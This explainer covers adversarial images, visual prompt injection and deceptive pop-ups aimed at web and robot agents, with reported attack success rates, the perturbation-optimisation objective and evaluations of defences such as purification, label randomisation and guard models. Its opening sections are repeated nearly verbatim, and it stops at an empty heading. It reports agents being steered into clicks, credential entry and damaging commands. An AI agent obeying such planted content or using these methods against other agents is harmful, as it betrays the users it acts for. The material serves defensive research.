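# Adversarial attacks and misperception in the perception modules of multimodal AI agents

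## What agent perception is and how it can be misled

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button or sending a payment, and other software carries them out. The agent's perception module turns images, sound, text or sensor readings into input the language model can use. The language model has no other information about the page or room the agent is working in, so if the perception module gets a price wrong, the agent acts on the wrong price.

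A perception module may report something false because an attacker altered its input or planted something in it. It may also get an ordinary input wrong without any attacker, an error researchers call misperception.

Many current agents have no separate perception module. They run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and produces text. Their perception consists of ordinary software capturing the screen and the model processing the image. A computer-use agent receives only screenshots and acts by choosing screen coordinates. A browser-use agent receives a screenshot and a list of the page's interactive elements, and chooses from the list.

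### One step of a shopping agent

Suppose a user asks a browser-use agent to buy a carpet. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the agent's work into four stages, which repeat until the task is over.

1. Software takes a screenshot of the page and lists the elements the agent could act on, such as product cards, buttons and the search box. Each element gets a label, say a letter or a number. Some agents draw the labels onto the screenshot, while others pull the elements out of the page's code and pass them along as text.
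2. The vision-language model receives the user's request, the screenshot and the list, and writes a free-form answer. In one example from Han and colleagues, the answer states that the user wants a carpet and that the next action is to click element A. Matching "a carpet" to element A is called grounding.
3. A few lines of conventional code search that answer for a label and an action. They keep "A" and "click" and throw the rest away.
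4. The browser clicks whatever A stands for on the current page. The page changes, and the agent takes a new screenshot.

At the first stage, a false reading can come from the picture, since a seller controls the product photo and an advertiser controls the ad slot. It can also come from the list, because its descriptions are taken from page content or from software that reads text off the image. Some agents add a captioning model that describes each photo, and the main model receives a wrong caption in the same form as any other text. At the second stage, the model may choose the wrong card even when the picture and the list are both accurate, because two rugs look alike.

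The third stage discards evidence. Han and colleagues traced which parts of the model's answer affect the browser command and found that, on average, they could ignore 87.4% of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes in). If an answer described one rug but gave another rug's label, the agent would still click the rug with that label. The same letter can also label a different product the next time the page loads, so a label can be interpreted only with the list it came from.

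### How Liu, Li and colleagues sort the dangers

*Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a book-length survey, is the best-known attempt to classify these dangers. It separates intrinsic threats, which lie in the agent's own "brain" (the language model), perception or action, from extrinsic ones, which arise when the agent interacts with memory stores, other agents or its surroundings. In the first version, of 31 March 2025, section 19.1, "Perception Safety Threats", divides these threats into adversarial attacks and misperception. A revised version appeared on 2 August 2025, and the outline reprinted in RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2026) keeps perception among the intrinsic threats.

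Liu, Li and colleagues group adversarial attacks by four channels, including text and images. In text, swapping a synonym or a few characters can degrade a model's performance, and researchers have built suffixes that push a model towards harmful output when added to many different prompts. The defences that Liu, Li and colleagues list include content filters, and language models that clean up a suspicious input before the main model receives it. In images, small alterations can make a vision-language model produce output that an attacker chose. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on both altered and clean images. Another defence uses an image-generating model to remove the alterations.

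Sound is the third channel. DolphinAttack (2017) used ultrasound to deliver voice commands that microphones pick up but people cannot hear. EarArray, a defence against it, relies on the way ultrasound weakens as it travels. Other systems learn the patterns of normal speech and flag audio that departs from them.

The last channel covers all other sensors. Attackers can make LiDAR, the laser ranging used in self-driving cars, register phantom obstacles, and they can spoof GPS so that a drone miscalculates its position. Sound can also disturb a camera's stabiliser enough to blur the picture, though Liu, Li and colleagues list this attack under images.

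### Where the classification strains

The classification of prompt injection is odder than that of the camera attack. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent was only meant to read as data, such as a line in a web page telling the agent to abandon its task. Liu, Li and colleagues put it under the brain, but they also list web pages that carry such instructions under action, as "supply chain attacks", and include some of the same work a third time among threats from the digital environment. They cite one paper, by Greshake and colleagues, under both brain and action. They also list adversarial suffixes twice, as a jailbreak of the brain and as a textual attack on perception, and count LiDAR and GPS spoofing as intrinsic in one chapter and extrinsic in the next.

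Some overlap in a survey is fine, but this survey separates attacks that can occur together. In the shopping agent example, a pop-up with an instruction to click elsewhere and a doctored rug photo can appear in the same screenshot. Anyone using the survey to decide what to check in a screenshot would find half the problem under perception and would have to look for the rest in other chapters. Based on the survey's own evidence, I think this happens because it assigns a whole type of attack to one part of the agent, though the division into parts is itself sensible.

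## What agent perception is and how it can be misled

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button or sending a payment, and other software carries them out. The agent's perception module is the part that turns images, sound, text or sensor readings into something the language model can use. The language model has no other source of information about the current page or room, so if the module misreads a price, the agent acts on the wrong one.

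A perception module sometimes produces a false report because an attacker has altered the input or planted something in it. The module can also get an ordinary input wrong without an attacker, an error researchers call misperception.

Many current agents have no separate perception module. They run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and produces text. Perception is split between ordinary software that captures the screen and the model, which processes the image. A computer-use agent receives only screenshots and acts by choosing screen coordinates. A browser-use agent receives a screenshot and a list of the page's interactive elements, and chooses from the list.

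### One step of a shopping agent

Suppose a user asks a browser-use agent to buy a carpet. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work into four stages, which repeat until the task is over.

1. Software takes a screenshot of the page and lists the elements the agent could act on, such as product cards, buttons and the search box. Each element gets a label, say a letter or a number. Some agents draw the labels onto the screenshot, while others pull the elements out of the page's code and pass them along as text.
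2. The vision-language model receives the user's request, the screenshot and the list, and writes a free-form answer. In Han and colleagues' example, the answer states that the user wants a carpet and that the next action is to click element A. Matching "a carpet" to element A is called grounding.
3. A few lines of conventional code search that answer for a label and an action. They keep "A" and "click" and throw the rest away.
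4. The browser clicks whatever A stands for on the current page. The page changes, and the agent takes a new screenshot.

At the first stage, a false reading can enter through the picture, since a seller controls the product photo and an advertiser controls the ad slot. It can also enter through the list, whose descriptions come from page content or from software that reads text off the image. Some agents add a captioning model to describe each photo, and a wrong caption reaches the main model as ordinary text. At the second stage, the model may choose the wrong card even when the picture and list are accurate, because two rugs look alike.

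The third stage matters because it discards evidence. Han and colleagues traced which parts of the model's answer affect the browser command, and on average they could ignore 87.4% of the tokens (word fragments). If an answer described one rug but gave the label of another, the agent would still click the rug with that label. The same label can also refer to a different product the next time the page loads, so it can be interpreted only with the list it came from.

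### How Liu, Li and colleagues sort the dangers

*Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, a book-length survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), divides these dangers into intrinsic and extrinsic threats. Intrinsic threats lie in the agent's own parts, which are a "brain" (the language model), perception and action. Extrinsic threats arise when the agent interacts with memory stores, other agents or its surroundings. In the first version, of 31 March 2025, section 19.1, "Perception Safety Threats", is divided into adversarial attacks and misperception. Liu, Li and colleagues revised the survey on 2 August 2025, and the outline in RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2026) still lists perception among the intrinsic threats.

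Liu, Li and colleagues group adversarial attacks into four channels, including text and images. In text, swapping a synonym or a few characters can degrade a model's performance, and researchers have built suffixes that push a model towards harmful output when added to many different prompts. Liu, Li and colleagues list defences including content filters and language models that clean up a suspicious input before the main model receives it. In images, small alterations can make a vision-language model produce output that an attacker chose. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on both altered and clean images. Another uses an image-generating model to remove the alteration.

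Sound is the third channel. DolphinAttack, from 2017, used ultrasound to deliver voice commands that microphones pick up but people cannot hear. EarArray defends against it using the way ultrasound weakens as it travels. NormDetect learns the patterns of normal speech and flags departures from them.

The last channel covers every other sensor. Attackers can make LiDAR, the laser ranging that self-driving cars use, register phantom obstacles, and they can spoof GPS so that a drone miscalculates its position. They can also use sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture. Liu, Li and colleagues list this attack under images, even though the attacker uses sound.

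### Where the classification strains

Liu, Li and colleagues classify prompt injection even more oddly than the camera attack. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent was only meant to read as data, such as a line in a web page telling the agent to abandon its task. They put it under the brain, but they also put web pages that carry such instructions under action, as "supply chain attacks", and some of the same work under threats from the digital environment. They classify the adversarial suffixes both as a jailbreak of the brain and as a textual attack on perception. They count LiDAR and GPS spoofing as intrinsic threats in one chapter and extrinsic threats in the next.

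A survey can reasonably divide an agent into parts, even if its categories overlap, but assigning a whole type of attack to one part causes problems. In the shopping agent example, a pop-up with an instruction to click elsewhere and a doctored rug photo can arrive in the same screenshot. An engineer using the survey to decide what to check in a screenshot would find only half the problem under perception and would have to look for the rest in other chapters.

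There is a case, though, for treating injection separately from misperception. An agent that obeys a pop-up may have read every word correctly and erred only in treating the words as an order. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots rather than web agents, classifies an attack by the first point at which the attacker makes the system's information untrustworthy, and records the technique separately. If a robot's camera correctly reads a malicious sign and the robot obeys it, the failure concerns authority, because the robot took a command from an object in its surroundings. If the attacker distorts the pixels, the light or the audio, the failure lies in the signal. A robot needs separate defenses against these failures, because fixing one does not fix the other. It has to track where an instruction came from and what that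 instruction may change, and its perception has to hold up under distorted signals.

Even with this distinction, some attacks fit both categories. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a "visual prompt injection" that uses an optimised image patch inside an advertising slot. The patch is an altered image, but it is also designed to convey a malicious meaning to the model.

Other classifications differ on where prompt injection belongs. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, a Google DeepMind study counts instructions hidden in a web page's code as attacks on perception. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, puts prompt injection at the layer where agents use tools, one of seven layers, none of which is called perception. Chu rightly objects that sorting by attack type groups together attacks that need different defences.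 The label "adversarial inputs", for example, covers both a numerical perturbation and a poisoned document in the agent's memory, and a fix for one does nothing for the other. The objection applies to *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which groups threats by kind of model and kind of attack.

Liu, Li and colleagues use "misperception" more loosely. They attribute it to the limitations of language models, list sensor noise and poor lighting among its causes, and then discuss people who misjudge public opinion because a vocal minority drowns out everyone else. An agent could draw the wrong conclusion from a skewed set of posts even if it read every post correctly, and a better camera or image encoder would not help. This is an error of inference from a biased sample, and calling it misperception makes the term cover nearly any false belief.

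Two facts are more useful than the chapter headings for judging a particular case: whether the perception module accurately reported what was in front of it, and whether someone tried to mislead the agent. An attacker can mislead the agent with a doctored photo, which produces a false report, or with a readable pop-up, which produces a true one. When an agent misreads a blurry price tag, the report is false but there is no attacker.

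### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. For an image the attacker's problem has a standard form. Let *x* be the original image, *q* the rest of the input (the user's request and the list of elements), and *y\** the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\; q,\; y^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every colour value } i.$$

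The altered image must also remain a valid image, with no colour value below the minimum or above the maximum. The loss *L* measures how unlikely the model finds the attacker's output. For an output of *M* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P\left(y^{*}_{j} \mid y^{*}_{<j},\; x+\delta,\; q\right),$$

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Take an output of a single token, the label B. If the model gives B a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. If the altered image raises that probability to 90%, the loss drops to about 0.1, and the agent will very probably click B.

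The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to each colour value in an image or each sample in an audio clip. Han and colleagues set it at 16/255 for WebMirage, their attack on web agents. Digital images usually store red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by at most 16, or about 6% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136, while a value of 250 can rise only to 255. The change to any one pixel is modest, but a thumbnail of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 colour values, and the attacker can choose all the changes together.

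Perturbation budgets are easy to misread. When Liu, Li and colleagues mention web agents misled "with 5% pixels manipulation", the 5% is the share of pixels the attacker changes, not the size of each change. A small ε doesn't guarantee that the alteration will go unnoticed or that the damage will be small. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that one wrong movement by a robot changes its camera's next view, which can lead to another wrong movement. A pop-up needs no such budget because it can work while fully visible.

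### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, including its gradients, which show whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Liu, Guo and colleagues add a grey-box attacker in between, who might know the system's architecture but not all its parameters.

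A white-box attack requires full access to a model, but not necessarily to the victim's computer. Han and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to an openly available model while preparing the image. Once the agent is running, the attacker controls only that image and cannot edit the page's code or see the user's request. For a closed model, the attacker has to rely on black-box methods or on transfer, in which an attack built on one model works against another.

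An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Stopping last year's attacks is a fairly weak test of a filter, because a real attacker who learns about the filter will try to get around it. Han and colleagues use "adaptive defenses" to mean defences tailored to the WebMirage attack. These reduced the attack's success only when they also badly impaired the agent's ordinary work.

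The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent that refuses to click anything has a rate of zero but is useless, so this measure should be read together with two others. Clean accuracy is how often the agent does its task correctly when nobody is attacking. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence flags as attacks.

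The attack success rate also depends on what the experimenters count. Han and colleagues include only tasks that the agent completes without an attack and in which it initially chooses something other than the attacker's item, so each success is a change of behaviour. But if an agent completed only half its tasks without an attack, a 90% success rate on that half would be 45% of all tasks. Han and colleagues also require the browser to carry out the click, which is a stricter test than getting the model to write the right words. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that the looser test overstates the danger in robots, because a robot cannot perform many of the actions its model agrees to.

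Because attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag many more harmless pages than hostile ones. For example, a detector might catch 95% of attacks and wrongly flag 2% of harmless pages. If one page in a thousand were hostile, then out of 100,000 pages it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise 1,998 false alarms. A user who reviewed every alert would see about 21 harmless pages for each real attack.

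## Altered images that change what a web agent clicks

Han and colleagues built WebMirage to test whether one slightly altered product photo can make a browser-use agent click that product's listing. They ran 1,710 tasks on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com, and 540 more in VisualWebArena, a sandbox of mock sites. They swapped the photo inside a browser they controlled, so the altered version never reached the real sites or their users. They counted an attack as a success only if it changed the agent's click on a task the agent passed when unattacked.

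WebMirage changed the click in 91.9% of cases, a simple average over four agent set-ups, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the best earlier method. WebMirage's success rates ranged from 85.4% to 96.2% and were highest in the two sandbox set-ups. These rates come from page arrangements that the researchers had used while preparing the image. On new arrangements of the public sites, the success rate fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points.

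The agents clicked the altered listing only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time when it was unrelated to the user's request, so users would not discover a seller's trick through absurd purchases. On the public sites, the SeeAct agent clicked the attacker's listing in 90.0% of runs and finished the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Most of the runs that stalled after the click hit a login page, a pop-up or a page that failed to load.

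Raising the perturbation budget, the most each colour value could change, from 8 to 16 out of 255 increased WebMirage's success rate on retail tasks from 73.2% to 93.8%. Raising it to 32 increased the rate to 98.9%. In a separate test with four products on a page, success rose from 62.8% when the photo filled 2% of the screenshot to 97.4% when it filled 10%. The small thumbnails on Care.com probably explain part of the weaker result there (69% to 80%). Requests on that site also tend to depend on written details, such as a babysitter's experience, which a photo cannot supply.

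### Why the attack survives a new layout

A product's position, neighbours and label can all change when the page reloads. Chameleon targets one fixed command, such as "click C". If the attacker's product gets a different label, even an attack that always produces that command will make the agent click someone else's product.

Han and colleagues prepared each image against many simulated versions of the page. They changed the neighbouring products and the photo's position, and rebuilt the list of labels each time, so the target was always the photo's label in that version. An alteration that works only beside a particular product or in one position does badly on this test. They also tried to control only the few words of the model's answer that the browser uses. When they tried to control the whole answer, average success was 70.4%.

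Layout still makes some difference. In a controlled test with four suitable products, the success rate fell from 96.8% to 85.6% when the photo moved to unfamiliar positions, and to 80.0% when its neighbours changed as well.

### Captions, clicks and consequences

In the best-known earlier study, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 adversarial tasks by hand for VisualWebArena. Their attacker alters one image covering less than 5% of the page's pixels and succeeds up to 67% of the time. When Han and colleagues reran the method, it succeeded in only 8.9% to 15.6% of cases.

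The 67% success rate came from an agent that used an openly available captioning model alongside its main model, GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues could inspect this captioner fully, and they altered the photo so that its caption contained the attacker's instructions, a form of prompt injection. With GPT-4o as the main model, 92% of captions carried the attacker's text, but the agent pursued the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks. Without the open captioner, the researchers had to rely on attacks developed on other image models transferring to the agent. The success rate was then 19% when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% when it had no captions.

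In their sandbox rerun, Han and colleagues also attacked a captioner, but the main model was CogVLM, an open model that may be less likely than GPT-4V to follow an instruction in a caption. The agents on the public sites have no captioner, so the researchers instead attacked the model's written explanation of its choice, which the agent's software discards before clicking.

The two studies also defined success differently. Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it achieved the attacker's goal, which for some goals required only a wrong answer to the user, such as a false colour or price. Han and colleagues counted only a browser click on one particular listing. The rerun therefore shows that a caption attack steers clicks poorly, but not that the 67% was wrong.

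Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, measured how much of an attack gets lost between words and consequences. They placed an altered image on web pages that a computer-use agent reads during a harmless task. The aim was to make the agent open a terminal and run a damaging command, for instance one that copies a private key. Over 600 cases with five open models:

- the model produced the attacker's text in 84.5%;
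- the agent's software accepted the output as the intended action in 47.0%;
- the computer's files or services actually changed in 20.3%.

The researchers measured the first rate offline and the other two on live pages, so some of the drop between them comes from small differences in how a browser displays the image. Even so, the gap can be very large. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the attacker's text every time but never caused the damage, while Qwen3.5-4B caused it in 55.8% of cases. A study that measured only the text would have ranked UI-TARS as the more dangerous of the two.

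Unlike WebMirage, the AgentHijack image was also sensitive to its position. It produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials at its original position, but in none of the 96 trials across eight shifted positions.

### Newer models and commercial models

WebMirage has a serious limitation as a guide to current products. The six models the attacker has full access to are small and mostly date from 2023 and 2024. Images built on one model worked 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on its close relatives, such as a later version, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families.

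Newer open models are also vulnerable. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, attacked four of them, including Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V, running as computer-use agents in a mock shop with five products. Their method, PRAC, alters a product's photo so that the model's attention (the weights that decide how much each part of the input counts) concentrates on that product, without targeting a particular output. The agents chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time, against 20.7% with the original photo, at half of WebMirage's usual budget. The same images worked almost as well on three of four models that other developers had adapted from the originals. A shopping agent built on a popular open model may therefore inherit the weakness, and the attacker doesn't need to see the finished agent.

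In these experiments, the attacker's product is usually one the user might reasonably have accepted. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes a choice the user would be less likely to accept. An altered image made a shopping agent pick the expensive item over a cheap one in 82% of scenarios, compared with 4% without the attack, though the agent used an older open model.

Results on commercial models are mixed. PRAC images shifted the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano by only a few points. But in August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues had far more success against five larger and newer systems in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They altered photos, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, so that open image models would represent each one like a chosen second picture, then sent them to the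 commercial models. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows similar failures in the ordinary browser versions of commercial chatbots, which described an altered image of a panda as a dog.

Jia and colleagues gave the model only an altered photo and a prompt to describe it. They counted the attack as successful if another model judged that the description matched that of the attacker's picture. A product photo on a shop page is a much smaller part of the model's input and has text beside it. Wu and colleagues tested both factors in a simulation of their transfer attack. The attack succeeded 55% of the time when the image was half as wide as the screenshot and had no accompanying text, but 13% of the time when the image was one-sixteenth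 of the screenshot's width and had text describing the original. An image altered by a transfer attack can therefore clearly make a leading commercial model misperceive it, but its ability to direct a click on a crowded page is unproven and probably much weaker.

### From web pages to robots

For robots, the question is whether a printed pattern can have the same effect as an altered image file. The file reaches the model more or less intact, but a printed pattern has to work through a camera, at varying distances and angles and in varying light. WebMirage copes with changes in the items around an image and in its position on the page, which is a different problem from coping with these physical conditions.

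*ADVEDM* (2025) alters digital images to attack the vision-language models that control robots. Its transfer test used 100 ordinary photographs, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 among the targets. Success rates for its two methods were roughly 20% and 30% lower than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the model, but still substantial. Because the test covered models a robot might use, it gives only indirect evidence about how a robot would respond to a printed sign. Liu, Guo and colleagues reviewed 58 records of attacks on robots and similar agents and found that research had concentrated on perception and action interfaces. They still list physical realizability among the open problems.

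### Cleaning the image

The defence that takes the least effort is to process every photo before the agent sees it, to try to destroy the alteration. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blur averages neighbouring pixels, and random noise masks small changes. Han and colleagues applied all three to every product photo on the page. Accuracy without an attack was 100% before this processing because they had kept only tasks the agent passed.

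| Defence against WebMirage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Only the strongest noise makes much difference, and it also makes the agent fail about two in five tasks that it used to pass.

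JPEG compression seems to work far better against PRAC. At the same quality setting, it cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, close to the 20% expected by chance with five products. PRAC's smaller budget may be part of the reason. But when Seip and Hein accounted for compression in preparing the images, the success rate rose back to 53.3%. Shops routinely compress the photos that sellers upload, so a real attacker would have reason to plan for compression even without knowing about the defence.

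Other defences check the agent's reasoning or its inputs. Wu and colleagues captioned each image separately and overrode any text that disagreed with those captions, which cut the success rate of their captioner attack to nearly zero. This requires an extra model call for every image, and most pages in their tests had more than ten images. A similar check barely helped against WebMirage, which still succeeded 90.5% of the time, because the attack can work without a false caption. With a detector for planted instructions, it succeeded 86.5% of the time.

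Adding a second model to review the agent's work can make attacks more likely to succeed. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a reviewer that received accurate captions lowered attack success from 31% to 25%. When the reviewer received the attacker's captions too, attack success rose to 36% because the reviewer approved bad actions and sometimes rejected good ones.

### Randomised labels

WebMirage targets the label that the model outputs, so Han and colleagues also tried replacing simple labels such as "A" with new six-character codes at every step. An attacker who prepares an image in advance cannot know these codes. On retail tasks with SeeAct, the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%.

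Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed correctly, fell from 100% to 15.9% because the models mostly could not work with the codes. An agent that rarely clicks the right product will also rarely click the attacker's. Consistent with this, Phi-3-Vision coped best with the codes, with 29.4% clean accuracy, and was also fooled most often by the attack, at 17.7%. For LLaVA-v1.5 and MiniCPM-o, the attack succeeded slightly more often than the agent completed its ordinary task.

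The idea may still be sound, since developers could train a model to handle random codes. Han and colleagues leave open whether the protection would last once the agent worked again.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise. To purify a suspicious image, a defender adds enough noise to swamp the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The result should resemble the unaltered image. Seip and Hein dismissed this approach as too slow for an agent that must process a screenshot at every step.

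Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested defences on a mock shop page with five products and an agent running Qwen3-VL-8B. Their attacker could change colour values in the photos by up to 64 out of 255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable, and designed the changes to survive compression and resizing. With a fast version of an existing purifier, the agent still chose correctly on 85.0% of attacked pages, and its accuracy on clean pages fell by 3 points. With JPEG compression, added noise or reduced colour depth, at settings that lowered clean accuracy no more than the purifier did, it chose correctly on at most 40.0% of attacked pages. The agent combined four cleaned copies to make its decision, and each copy took about one second to produce on a data-centre GPU, compared with 46 seconds for the original purifier.

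An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the purifier and optimised through it, removed much of this advantage. Accuracy on attacked pages dropped from 87.5% (measured over a slightly wider set of attacks) to 57.5%. A stronger purifier setting kept it at 80.8% but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points. These figures are upper bounds, since a better attack could reduce them further. With JPEG compression, which lowered clean accuracy by a similar amount, accuracy on attacked pages fell to 8.3%.

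Small print is harder to preserve than product photos. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image to the diffusion model's native size, as earlier purifiers do, lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues reduced the loss to 4.0 points by cleaning the full-size image in overlapping tiles and taking a vote over 20 cleaned copies. Each copy takes 1.41 seconds, so one image takes about 28 seconds if the copies run one after another. Seip and Hein's objection therefore still partly applies to pages that the agent has to read closely.

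### Adversarial training

Purification leaves the model as it is, whereas adversarial training changes it. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). In the notation of the previous section, with *y* as the correct answer and θ as the model's parameters, the developer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L_{\theta}(x+\delta,\; q,\; y)\right].$$

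The inner part searches for the change δ, within the budget, that makes the correct answer least likely. The outer part adjusts the model so that its average loss on those worst cases is low. For a shopping agent, *y* would be the right rug's label, and the model would learn to give that label however a seller altered the photos within the budget.

If the inner search takes ten steps, each training step needs roughly eleven times the usual computation. The training also prepares the model only for the kind and size of change used in training. A developer who trained at 8/255 would have little assurance that the model could withstand Lin and colleagues' attack at 64/255, and a seller can make large changes to a photo as long as it remains recognisable to shoppers.

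Seip and Hein urge developers of open models to show that their models can resist such attacks, through adversarial training or other means. Neither they nor Han and colleagues trained a model this way, so their attacks' high success rates are weak evidence of how an adversarially trained agent would do.

### Certified robustness

All the defences so far rest on tests, and a cleverer attack may beat them. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated radius can alter the answer. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *p<sub>A</sub>* under the noise, and every other answer at most *p<sub>B</sub>*,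 then the vote cannot change within the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is a straight-line distance: square the change to every colour value, add up the squares and take the root. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than absolutely. It also says only that the answer will stay the same. If the agent picks the wrong rug on the clean page, the certificate protects the wrong rug.

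For web agents, the certified radius can be far smaller than the change an attacker makes. Noise with a standard deviation of 9 on the 0 to 255 scale is about as strong as the noise that cut clean accuracy to 58.5% in Han and colleagues' test. With that noise, the certified radius would be about 21 if the winning answer had a probability of 99% and the runner-up 1%. An attacker who changes all 120,000 colour values of a 200 by 200 thumbnail by 16 moves the image a distance of about 5,500, more than 250 times as far. Training the model on noisy images would improve its accuracy under noise, but it could not close a gap of that size. At the same probabilities, certifying against this attacker would require noise with a standard deviation about nine times the entire colour range, which would completely obscure the rug.

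## Deceptive pop-ups and hidden voice commands

Cleaning a screenshot or training a model to withstand altered pixels does not stop an agent from reading a pop-up correctly and obeying it. To plant such a pop-up, an attacker needs only a place on the page, such as an advertising slot. The pop-ups in earlier test sets usually spelled out the harmful task, which made them fairly easy to catch. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder set, AdaptiveVPI, with pop-ups that look like the ones people click through every day.

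### Pop-ups with a hidden destination

Each AdaptiveVPI pop-up has a short notice and one button. The notice may be a check that the visitor is human, a prompt to sign in, or a request for permission, for instance to send price alerts. The button starts a file download, opens a sign-in page that the attacker controls, or opens a page with an "Allow" button. The button's link address is in the page's code but not in the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues combined six notices, three destinations and ten websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC, to make 180 pages for each kind of agent, 360 in all. The agents worked on local mock-ups with made-up passwords and harmless files.

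A browser-use agent's list of elements doesn't help much against deceptive pop-ups, because it gives each button's number, role and label but not the address it links to. A person with doubts could hover over the button to see that address.

Zhang and colleagues recorded how far each attack got. They counted an attack as diversion if the agent reached the attacker's page, engagement if it clicked or typed something there, and compromise if it requested the file, typed into the sign-in form or granted the permission. The compromise measure slightly overstates the attacker's success because it counts any text typed into the sign-in form, even if it isn't a password.

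With no defence, the attack compromised the browser-use agent in 89.3% of runs and the computer-use agent in 92.0%. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Whenever the computer-use agent reached an attacker's page, it completed the harmful step. The browser-use agent reached the attacker's page in every run that had one, but did nothing there in 15.3% of those runs. Counting only page visits would therefore have overstated the damage.

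### What the defences inspected

| Defence | What it inspects | Compromise, browser-use | Compromise, computer-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| WARD-2B, a small guard model | Task, screenshot and page code | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| Image classifier | Screenshot | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Text classifier | Page text | 89.3% | Not applicable |
| LLaVA with a detection prompt | Screenshot | 89.3% | 92.0% |
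| SnapGuard | Screenshot's visual statistics and wording | 15.9% | 24.3% |
| DeAction | Proposed action, with task, history and screenshot | 70.4% | 60.9% |
| Three warning prompts | Nothing (they add a warning to the agent's instructions) | 89.4% to 93.7% | 96.5% to 98.7% |
| Worked examples of refusals | Nothing (they add examples to the agent's instructions) | 90.9% | 36.9% |

Several of these defences work against cruder attacks. When Zhang and colleagues tested an older set of pop-ups that state the malicious task outright, WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each cut the browser-use agent's compromise rate from 35.1% to zero. The AdaptiveVPI notices contain no such statement for a detector to find. The text classifier could not read the pop-up's words at all, because they appeared only in the image.

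SnapGuard's low rates are less impressive than they look, because nearly all its alarms came from a general measure of the screenshot's appearance and had little to do with recognizing the deception.

DeAction checks whether the agent's next action fits the user's task. When the task was to find a cheap television, it flagged clicks on notification requests and browser extensions because they didn't help with the search. It missed more clicks on prompts to sign in or pass a human check, which are more plausible steps towards that goal. It also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent, but in only 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent.

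The warning prompts failed because an agent told to ignore planted instructions still has to recognise that a sign-in notice is a planted instruction. The worked examples taught the computer-use agent to dismiss similar pop-ups, but made no useful difference to the browser-use agent.

When the attackers knew how each defence worked and could make up to ten attempts per page, the compromise rate averaged about 92% for both kinds of agent.

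### The price of a strict detector

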